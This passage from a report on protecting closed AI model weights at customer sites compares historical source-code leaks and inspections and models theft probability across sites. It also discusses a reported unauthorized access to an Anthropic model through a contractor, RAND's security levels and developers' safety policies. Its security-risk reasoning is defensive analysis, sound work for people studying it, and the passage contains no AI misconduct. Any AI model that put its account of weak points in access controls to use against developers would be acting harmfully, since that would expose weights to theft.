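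These precautions address copying, but someone who reads the code can still remember a flaw. Six former US intelligence officials told Reuters that the review could help Moscow find weaknesses in ArcSight. However, nobody Reuters spoke to knew of a resulting hack, and an attacker would still have had to get past the military's other defenses. Echelon's president said he reported flaws to the Russian government only after telling the developer and getting its permission. That is only partly reassuring, since Echelon is also an official testing laboratory for the FSB, Russia's security service. HPE said the reviewers found no backdoors, but they may have found ordinary mistakes. Echelon's directors wrote in 2014 that they had found vulnerabilities in half the software they reviewed.

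The Pentagon bore much of the risk without having agreed to it. HPE hadn't told the agency that runs the military's networks about the review, and military contracts didn't specifically require HPE to. Reuters' *McAfee’s Latest Decision Could Change the Way Foreign Governments Conduct Cyber Warfare* (2017) reports that McAfee had stopped allowing such reviews that year and that Symantec had refused them since early 2016. Micro Focus, which bought ArcSight, said it would restrict reviews by "high-risk" governments and require its chief executive's approval.

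Congress then created a disclosure requirement for defense suppliers, which The Washington Times (2018) connects to the Reuters investigation. Steptoe's *DoD Proposes New Rules Requiring Disclosure of Foreign Access to Software Code* describes the Pentagon's 2024 proposal to implement it, which would require suppliers to report foreign code reviews they had allowed since August 2013. An AI developer that installs the same model in several countries' ministries should expect similar questions from each government.

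### Huawei's code in Banbury

The most thorough inspection on public record took place in Banbury, England, where the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei opened an evaluation center in 2010. Huawei owned the center, but Britain's National Cyber Security Centre chose which products it examined, and the staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* counts 38 staff at the end of 2018. When the center moved that year, British security officials and Huawei's headquarters both had to approve the new building, and Huawei accepted the new building as a place to keep all its source code.

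The inspectors reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues to British phone companies in 2018. The board blamed poor engineering rather than interference by the Chinese state.

The inspectors had more trouble showing that they were inspecting the right code. A vendor could show them clean source code and ship a program built from something else. To rule this out, inspectors compile the source themselves and compare the result with the shipped program, allowing for differences they can explain. Huawei's build process made this very hard because its virtual machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its tools could turn the same source into different programs on different days. By early 2019 one product had a repeatable build, but no British phone company could use that version of it. The board therefore couldn't be confident that the inspected code was the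 code running in British networks.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* describes progress in 2020, ten years after the center opened. That year Huawei supplied source code that inspectors could link to the shipped product for eight builds. It also promised to do the same for every official release of its network products sold in Britain from that December.

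A customer that wants to check the loader in a sealed appliance faces the same problem. The loader is far simpler than mobile network software, so taking ten years to solve the problem would be inexcusable. But the developer should make its builds repeatable before it ships anything, because Huawei's experience suggests that adding this later is very difficult.

No public report describes Huawei's code leaking from Banbury. The board's annual audit doesn't show whether any did, because it covered the center's independence from Huawei's headquarters but not physical access to the building or access to its computers. A spy might not have needed access to the center. In 2014 *Der Spiegel* reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the US National Security Agency had broken into Huawei's own network and obtained source code for some of its products.

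Politics damaged the arrangement more visibly than theft did. US sanctions on Huawei reduced the center's productivity, and in November 2020 Huawei moved it into a separate company to keep it running. By then, Britain had decided to remove Huawei's equipment from its 5G networks by 2027, even though the company had cooperated with inspectors for years.

### Copies on other people's computers

On February 12, 2004, Microsoft learned that parts of the Windows 2000 and Windows NT 4.0 source code were on the internet. *Windows Source Leak Traces Back to Mainsoft* (Mook, 2004) reported that the leak contained 30,915 files, dated July 2000, and that they had apparently come from a Linux computer at Mainsoft, an Israeli software company. Mainsoft had licensed the code since 1994 to help Windows programs run on other systems.

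The evidence against Mainsoft was that the files contained references to it. eWeek quotes the security expert Chris Wysopal, who thought somebody had probably broken into a badly secured Mainsoft machine. Another expert, cited in Information Security News, cautioned that somebody could have planted the references. Mainsoft acknowledged that the situation was serious and promised to cooperate. Thurrott (2004), in *Microsoft updates code leak statement, fingers Mainsoft*, reports that Microsoft accepted Mainsoft as the source. But Microsoft's published statement doesn't name the company, and only rules out a breach of Microsoft's own network and a leak through its code-sharing programs.

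Microsoft wrote to people who had downloaded the leaked Windows source code and placed warnings on file-sharing networks (Microsoft, 2004), but it couldn't retrieve the code. Within four days it was investigating an attack on Internet Explorer that somebody had reportedly developed by reading the leaked files, though it said the newest version of the browser already contained the fix. The damage seems to have been limited. According to Directions on Microsoft (2004), the files covered a small portion of Windows, and Microsoft said nobody could build a working copy from them.

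Windows code leaked again in 2017, this time from one of the sharing programs. Microsoft confirmed that files on an enthusiasts' website came from its Shared Source Initiative, which supplies code to computer makers and other partners. In both cases Microsoft had given the code to people with a legitimate use for it. Mistral had done the same with the model that a customer's employee leaked.

Microsoft has also shared details of security flaws it is about to fix, which stay secret for less time than source code. Its Active Protections Program, which began in 2008, sends these details to security vendors shortly before each monthly update so that they can start blocking attacks straight away. The details may include proof-of-concept code, a small program that triggers the flaw, which would be as useful to attackers as it is to defenders.

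In March 2012 Microsoft fixed a critical flaw in the Windows feature for controlling a computer remotely, and proof-of-concept code appeared online within hours. According to SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor From MAPP After NDA Violations*, Luigi Auriemma, the researcher who had found the flaw, recognized his own code in the program, which also contained markers used by Microsoft's security team. Microsoft acknowledged in *Proof of Concept Code Available for MS12-020* (2012) that the details appeared to match those it had shared with members of the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) under a strict non-disclosure agreement. In May the company expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, and tightened its controls.

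The markers pointed to the program, but Microsoft still had to find the member responsible. A different mark in each member's copy might have shortened the search. Expulsion was the only penalty Microsoft announced, which is mild for a company that may have been about to lose access anyway.

Chinese members came under suspicion twice more. Claims Journal reports that in 2021 Microsoft suspected at least two Chinese members of leaking details of flaws in its Exchange email servers before a worldwide hacking campaign. In July 2025 hackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency responsible for American nuclear weapons. Satter reports in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* that Microsoft told members about the flaws on June 24, July 3 and July 7, and first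 saw attempts to exploit them on July 7.

The timing is suggestive, and some experts took it as a sign that a member had misused the information. But a researcher had demonstrated the flaws at a hacking contest in May, so members weren't the only outsiders who knew about them. A Microsoft spokesman mentioned "multiple working theories", and the company declined to disclose the status of its inquiry. Beijing denied any involvement.

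Microsoft changed the rules without waiting for proof. A Chinese law of 2021 requires companies to report any vulnerability they find to the government within 48 hours. Members in countries with such laws no longer get proof-of-concept code. Microsoft's spokesman said they would receive a general description at the same time as the fix, though the program's current rules are slightly more generous:

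| Member | Notice before the monthly update |
|---|---|
| Subject to a law requiring disclosure | 6 hours, no proof-of-concept code |
| Proven record, no such law | 24 hours |
| Experienced and actively sharing data on threats | 5 days |

Microsoft also asks applicants to disclose any duty to report vulnerabilities to others. This seems a sensible practice for AI developers to adopt. A contract can't prevent a customer from obeying its own government, so a developer should ask which laws could force the customer to hand over the weights. If the answer is worrying, the developer can offer a smaller or older model.

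### The wrong suspect in the Symantec case

In January 2012, hackers calling themselves the Lords of Dharmaraja claimed to have taken source code for Symantec's Norton security software from Indian military intelligence servers. The story was believable because governments did ask software companies for their code, and Symantec at first said the break-in had happened at a third party, not on its own network.

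Within two weeks Symantec had changed its account, saying the code had been stolen from its own network in 2006. It apparently hadn't understood the extent of the theft at the time. The stolen code included the source for pcAnywhere, a program for controlling computers remotely, and Symantec advised customers to stop using the program until its flaws were fixed. Hackers later published the pcAnywhere code.

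An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. If its model appeared online a month after it shipped the first copy to a foreign ministry, everybody would suspect the ministry. Putting a different mark in each customer's copy would help, because a leaked file with no customer's mark would point to the developer or to a thief who had removed the mark. Symantec was looking for the source of a theft that was almost six years old, so a developer would also need to keep years of records of access to its own copies.

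### Code held in escrow

A customer that depends on software from a small vendor may want the source code in case the vendor fails. Under a source-code escrow agreement, the vendor deposits a copy with an independent agent, who releases it to the customer if the vendor goes bankrupt or stops supporting the product. Until then, the customer normally can't see the code.

When escrow fails, it is usually because vendors forget to deposit new versions or leave out something needed to compile the program, so agents offer to test deposits for an extra fee. There is no well-known case of thieves stealing valuable code from an escrow agent, but an agent would be reluctant to publicize one. The code is also fairly easy to protect, because the agent can keep it on a disconnected drive in a vault that people rarely need to open.

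A bank might want something similar for a closed model, since DORA requires an exit plan for important services. The agent could hold the means to renew the license on the bank's own appliance, so that the bank could keep using the model without ever being able to read it. The agent's signing key should work only for that bank, in case it leaks. Releasing readable weights would be a drastic remedy that most banks wouldn't need.

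### Which arrangements could work for weights

A reading room would protect weights even better than it protects source code. Suppose a visitor could put 5,000 weights on a screen and photograph one screen every second. For a model with a trillion weights:

- 1,000,000,000,000 ÷ 5,000 = 200 million photographs
- 200 million seconds ≈ 6.3 years

The visitor would also learn almost nothing by looking at the weights. A programmer reading source code can spot a mistake and remember it, but a person can't make sense of a list of weights.

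Customers want to run the model, and hardly any want to inspect its weights. The US military could run ArcSight while HPE kept the source code, because the compiled program was a separate file that was much harder to read. A model has no such separate version, so a customer running it needs the same weights that the developer wants to protect.

Supervising a deployed model the way a company supervises a source code review would also be impractical. If Echelon's reviewers had spent ten working days with ArcSight, HPE would have had to watch them for 80 hours, whereas a model that runs all year is in use for 8,760 hours.

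| Form of access | Can the outsider take a copy? | Can it use what it sees to find flaws? | Use for weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading room or read-only website | Only by slow means, such as photographing a screen | Yes | Protects them well, but customers can't run the model |
| Supervised inspection | Very difficult while somebody is watching | Yes | Short tests by outside specialists |
| Delivered copy | Yes | Yes | Daily use, with whatever protection the hardware and contract provide |
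| Escrow | Not before release | Not before release | Backup if the developer fails |

A closed model on a customer's premises therefore most resembles the delivered copies, which have the worst record. In some ways the comparison understates the risk. The Windows files were incomplete and more than three years old, while a stolen model would be complete and might be a few months old. Even careful screening of buyers hasn't kept criminals from getting copies of Cobalt Strike.

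In other ways the comparison is too harsh. As far as anyone knows, Mainsoft kept readable files on an ordinary computer, and anyone with access to it could copy them. Weights encrypted inside a sealed appliance would have been much harder to steal in the same break-in. The old leaks are a better guide to what happens when a developer gives customers readable weights, as Cohere does.

### The cases nobody hears about

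All of these cases became public because somebody posted the code, hackers boasted, or a reporter found the records. HPE had allowed Russian reviews for years before Reuters wrote about ArcSight. When an agency reviews Windows code without incident, it doesn't make the news, so a list of famous leaks makes sharing look more dangerous than it is.

Undetected thefts bias the record the other way. Suppose 100 agencies have each had access to Microsoft's code for ten years, and nobody has traced a leak to any of them. When an event hasn't occurred in *n* independent trials, statisticians use 3/*n* as a rough upper limit on its rate, with 95% confidence. For 1,000 agency-years:

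- If every leak became public, the limit would be 0.3% per agency per year.
- If only one leak in ten became public, it would be 3%.

Nobody knows the true share, and it surely depends on the thief. Hackers who want attention publish what they steal, while intelligence services have strong reasons to keep their thefts secret. The public record is therefore least informative about intelligence services, the thieves AI developers have most reason to fear.

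## How theft risk grows with the number of sites

When a developer supplies many customers, every copy contains practically the same weights, so a theft at any one site can expose them. The developer's overall risk therefore depends on the number of sites as well as the security of each.

Suppose there are *n* sites, each with the same yearly probability *p* of a theft, and that events at one site don't affect the others. One site gets through the year safely with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them do with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one theft is therefore:

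1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Sites | *p* = 0.01% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.6% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% |
| 200 | 2.0% | 18% | 87% |

If each of *n* sites has a yearly chance *p* of a theft, the chance of at least one theft in a year is close to *n* × *p* while that product is small, so doubling the number of sites roughly doubles the risk. A developer that wants to keep the yearly chance of a theft below 5% can supply only five sites if *p* is 1%. To supply 200 sites, it needs a *p* of about 0.026%, or one theft in 3,900 years of running a site.

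### When some sites are weaker

A weapons laboratory with armed guards and a factory with a server in an unlocked closet don't have the same *p*. The formula still works if each site has its own probability. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then 1 minus the product of every site's chance of a year without theft.

Say a developer has 190 good sites with a yearly risk of 0.1% each and ten weak ones with a risk of 5% each. The chance of at least one theft is 50%. The developer can then cut its list of customers in two ways:

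- Dropping 100 of the good sites lowers the chance to 45%.
- Dropping the ten weak sites lowers it to 17%.

Using the average risk for all 200 sites gives almost the same total, 49.9%, so an average is enough to estimate the overall risk. It doesn't help in deciding how to reduce that risk, because it doesn't show which ten sites account for most of it.

A thief who can choose a target will look for weak sites. Attempts therefore won't be spread evenly, and the true risk is higher than calculated.

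### One flaw at every site

The sites aren't independent either. If they all use the same appliance, somebody who finds a way into one can get into the others. A stolen attestation key, a bug in the loader, or a break-in at the company that administers the machines could have this effect.

Let *q* be the yearly probability that somebody finds such a shared flaw and uses it to steal the weights. The chance of at least one theft becomes:

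1 − (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Even if every site were otherwise perfect, the risk would never fall below *q*. Identical appliances can still be worth using, because the developer can engineer and test one design far better than 200 different ones. The table uses invented figures to compare sites that each make their own arrangements (*p* = 0.5%, no shared flaw) with sites that use one well-made appliance (*p* = 0.05%, *q* = 5%).

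| Sites | Separate arrangements | Identical appliances |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 5.2% |
| 50 | 22% | 7.3% |
| 200 | 63% | 14% |

With these numbers, the identical appliance is the safer choice for about a dozen sites or more. But most of the remaining risk then comes from a single event that the developer may not anticipate and that would expose every customer at once. *q* probably also rises with the number of sites, because more people have an appliance to study.

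Buying half the appliances from one chip maker and half from another does little to protect the model. If each design has a 5% risk of a flaw shared by all its appliances, using two designs raises the chance that at least one fails to 9.75%. Each failure exposes only half the sites, but a thief needs only one copy. Two designs help if a thief has to break both at the same site. If their flaws really are independent, the chance that both designs fail is 5% × 5%, or 0.25%.

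### The other copies

A site often holds more than one copy of a model, and some copies are kept elsewhere. Here is a hypothetical inventory for a developer with 50 customers who hold readable weights.

| Kind of copy | Number in a year | Risk for each | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running servers | 50 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| Spare servers | 10 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Backups | 50 | 0.2% | 9.5% |
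| Disks in transit | 200 | 0.02% | 3.9% |
| Retired disks | 100 | 0.05% | 4.9% |
| All copies | 410 | | 22% |

A developer that counted only the running servers would estimate its risk at 4.9%, less than a quarter of the total. RAND lists targeting extra, less secure copies as a separate attack method. The real cases it cites involve a laptop from the US Department of Veterans Affairs and a USB stick with Heathrow Airport's security files, among others.

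Encryption largely removes the risk in most of these rows. On a sealed appliance, a backup or lost disk is of little use to a thief who doesn't also have the key, so the developer can concentrate on the running servers, the spares and any local key device. This is perhaps the best argument for sealed appliances, and it holds even if they can't resist a determined owner.

### Allowing for the model's age

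A theft matters less as the model gets older. With the same straight-line decline as in the comparison with cracked games, a thief who steals a model at age *a* gets (1 − *a*/*L*)² of its original value, where *L* is its useful life in months. If a theft is equally likely in any month, and the developer ships the model at age *s*, adding up the possible losses over the rest of the model's life gives a total proportional to:

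(1 − *s*/*L*)³

Delaying deployment reduces the expected loss from theft because it shortens the period in which a theft would matter and lowers the value of what a thief would get. For a model with a useful life of twelve months, a delay of three months cuts the expected loss to 42% of what it would be without a delay, six months to about 13%, and nine months to less than 2%.

As before, this discount applies only to commercial value.

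### What could set *p*

All of these results depend on *p*, and nobody knows what it is.

Breach surveys are a poor guide to the theft of a terabyte of encrypted weights because they mostly count thefts of personal data from companies with ordinary security. They also miss the most capable thieves. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

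Data on insider theft has a similar gap, because it covers only people who were caught. RAND cites a US Defense Department finding that in almost 40% of cases where an employee was convicted of taking information, others had noticed worrying behavior before the arrest. That is a good reason to train staff to report such behavior, but it doesn't measure how many employees steal or how many of them are never suspected.

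Leaks of actual models would be the best evidence, but the only two well-known ones are Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and the Mistral model in 2024. In both cases outsiders had readable weights, but it is unclear how many outsiders had them. One leak suggests a *p* of 5% if Mistral had 20 early customers for a year, or 0.5% if it had 200.

Estimating *p* from experience would take too long. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 site-years without a theft, which would take 200 sites 15 calendar years. If the developer would learn of only one theft in ten, it would need 150 years, and the model would be obsolete by then.

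RAND's feasibility scores estimate whether a single attempt would succeed, so they don't give a yearly risk of theft. That risk also depends on the number of attempts, which could be large for a valuable model.

Paying skilled testers to attack installed appliances would probably do the most to narrow the range of estimates for *p*. If three good teams each failed after six months, a *p* of 5% would start to look too pessimistic. In the meantime, a developer should test its decision with *p* at both 0.1% and 1%. If 50 sites are acceptable at 0.1% but not at 1%, the decision depends on a more precise estimate of *p* than the developer has.

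### The Mythos incident

In April 2026, Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, to about 40 companies, including Microsoft, Apple and Google. Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release. A handful of people in a private Discord chat reportedly got access on the day of the announcement (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*).

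One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that person's access and guessed the model's online location from details of Anthropic's past practices that hackers had obtained from another company, Mercor. Anthropic's spokesperson said the incident was confined to a vendor's environment and affected none of Anthropic's own systems, according to SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos*.

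The group used the model without authorization, but nobody has reported that they copied the weights, so the incident can't be counted as a theft in any estimate of *p*.

It is still useful evidence about what happens when more people get access. David Lindner, a security chief Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, pointed out that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, and said "It was bound to happen." The arithmetic supports him. If 4,000 people each have a 1-in-10,000 chance of letting somebody in, the chance that at least one does is 33%. Lindner also inferred that China must already have breached the model, but that doesn't follow.

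The group also got in through a vendor, using information from a breach at another company, Mercor. A developer that counts only its customers will miss people who get in this way. The Mercor information could presumably have helped attackers target any vendor that used the same naming conventions.

### RAND's five levels

In 2024 RAND sorted attackers into five groups by their resources and defined a security level (SL) for resisting each one. A layer of defense counts as independent if it should hold even when every other layer has failed.

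| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Rules on copies | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Mostly in cloud data centers | Not specified |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Servers only; the organization tracks copies or searches for stray ones | Not specified |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few central locations; no third-party service has access to the weights | 2 |
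| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups on standard operations | Physically separate storage; third parties never have access | 4 |
| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | A completely isolated network, except for production use | 8 |

RAND advises keeping all copies on a limited number of controlled and monitored systems, because many other protections depend on it. At SL3, making another full copy requires approval from several people, including a senior executive, and only about 20 people should be able to make one. A developer that ships 200 appliances and replaces the model on them every few months would need those approvals constantly, and might start to treat them as a formality.

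On-premises deployment is hard to fit into these levels. RAND lists it among the five settings it considered and describes it as a separate organization running the model independently. But a customer that can read the weights on its own server has the access SL3 rules out. A sealed appliance might meet SL3 if the customer can't get into it. SL4 would also require the appliance to withstand physical attack, which makers of current chips don't promise.

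The experts agreed on the lower security levels but not the higher ones. Some thought SL3 was enough against any attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve in 2024.

Later work has extended the levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for data centers that develop frontier models. It is linked to a wider effort, which the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes as having more than 50 participants from AI developers, chip suppliers, data centers and government security circles. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the lead author of the original levels, proposes a national program to reach the top level. A later RAND report adds five matching levels for research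 know-how. NIST, the US standards agency, is adapting its general catalog of security controls to AI systems.

Most of this work concerns the sites where developers build and keep their best models. That focus makes sense because those sites hold the newest weights, but a standard for the developer's own data center won't protect a copy held at a bank.

### What developers' own rules require

The leading developers publish safety frameworks, which set out how much protection a model needs as it becomes more capable.

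Anthropic used to have a rule that if a model requiring its ASL-3 protections ran in a partner's environment, Anthropic had to document how it would still meet the ASL-3 standard there. The rule was part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which defined ASL-3 as a set of protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make weapons such as biological ones.

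The standard had limits that matter more on a customer's premises than on Anthropic's. It didn't aim to stop state programs that specifically targeted the company. Anthropic (2026) records that the May 2025 revision also excluded sophisticated insiders. Previously, the standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. The policy defined a sophisticated insider as somebody who has access to the systems that process the weights, or can request it. A customer's system administrator fits that definition, so an on-premises site could have met the standard without protecting the model from the person most able to steal it.

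Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. For models that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons, the policy recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4, but it doesn't commit Anthropic to doing so alone. The main text no longer has a separate clause for partners' environments. A designated officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy, so Anthropic presumably reviewed the deal to put Claude in AWS's racks. Anthropic must also publish a risk report every three to six months that covers the security of its publicly deployed models. Those reports would be a good place to state how many outside sites hold its weights.

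OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* ties safeguards to two capability thresholds. OpenAI doesn't deploy a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development. An outside analysis, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, explains that High capability in biology and chemistry, hacking, or AI research triggers security controls. These thresholds depend on what the model can do, and they give no reason to protect a copy less because it is in a customer's building.

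In 2026 OpenAI promised to recommend security controls to outside organizations for their riskier tests of very capable models. The controls would not be required, and customers who run a model for years arguably need them more than testers do. By August OpenAI was preparing another version of its safety framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. The new version could add a rule for customers' sites.

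The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework used the five levels. They recommended roughly SL2 for most of the dangerous capabilities they tracked, and SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up AI research. Because the recommended level depends on the model's capabilities, a copy of Gemini on an air-gapped server should meet the same level as a copy in Google's own data center. Google would find this hard to check in a building it can't see into.

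### Which model to ship, and where

A developer can lower its risk by supplying fewer sites, shipping an older or smaller model, or having a vendor run the machines. The table compares some of these policies using invented figures. It assumes that a model loses its value over twelve months and that vendor staff cut the risk at each site by three quarters. It also assumes that using a vendor raises *q* from 2% to 3%, because the vendor's own systems reach every site. The table gives expected loss as a share of the model's value when new.

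| Policy | Sites | *p* | *q* | Chance of a theft in a year | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newest model, run by customers | 200 | 0.1% | 2% | 20% | 6.6% |
| Fewer customers | 50 | 0.1% | 2% | 6.8% | 2.3% |
| Run by a vendor | 200 | 0.025% | 3% | 7.7% | 2.6% |
| Customers share sites | 10 | 0.1% | 2% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Six-month-old model | 200 | 0.1% | 2% | 20% | 0.8% |
| Six-month-old model, 50 sites, run by a vendor | 50 | 0.025% | 3% | 4.2% | 0.2% |

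Sharing sites looks like a good way to limit theft risk, because the risk depends on the number of sites rather than the number of customers. Twenty banks, for example, could share one secure data center in their own country. The usual banking and health rules don't require a machine in the customer's own building, so many customers could accept this, though those that want physical control for its own sake won't. However, a shared site would be a more tempting target, so its *p* might well be higher than 0.1%.

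Shipping an older model does the most to reduce the commercial loss, but customers will like this policy least. If free open-weight models are only a few months behind, a six-month-old closed model may no longer be ahead of them. A three-month delay might be a better compromise.

A smaller model is less valuable to a thief, but it is faster to copy and runs on cheaper hardware. Deploying one is therefore a sensible defense against governments, which want the best model and can afford to run it, but is less useful against a careless employee with a portable drive.

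If a model's theft could contribute to a catastrophe, the relevant figure is the chance of any theft at all, not the last column of the table, because age doesn't make such a model safe. Even the lowest chance of theft in the table is about 3% a year. If a developer's own framework calls for SL4, it shouldn't put the model in buildings it doesn't control until the hardware can withstand physical attack. It can still sell customers who want on-premises deployment a less capable model, or offer them the dangerous one as a hosted service.
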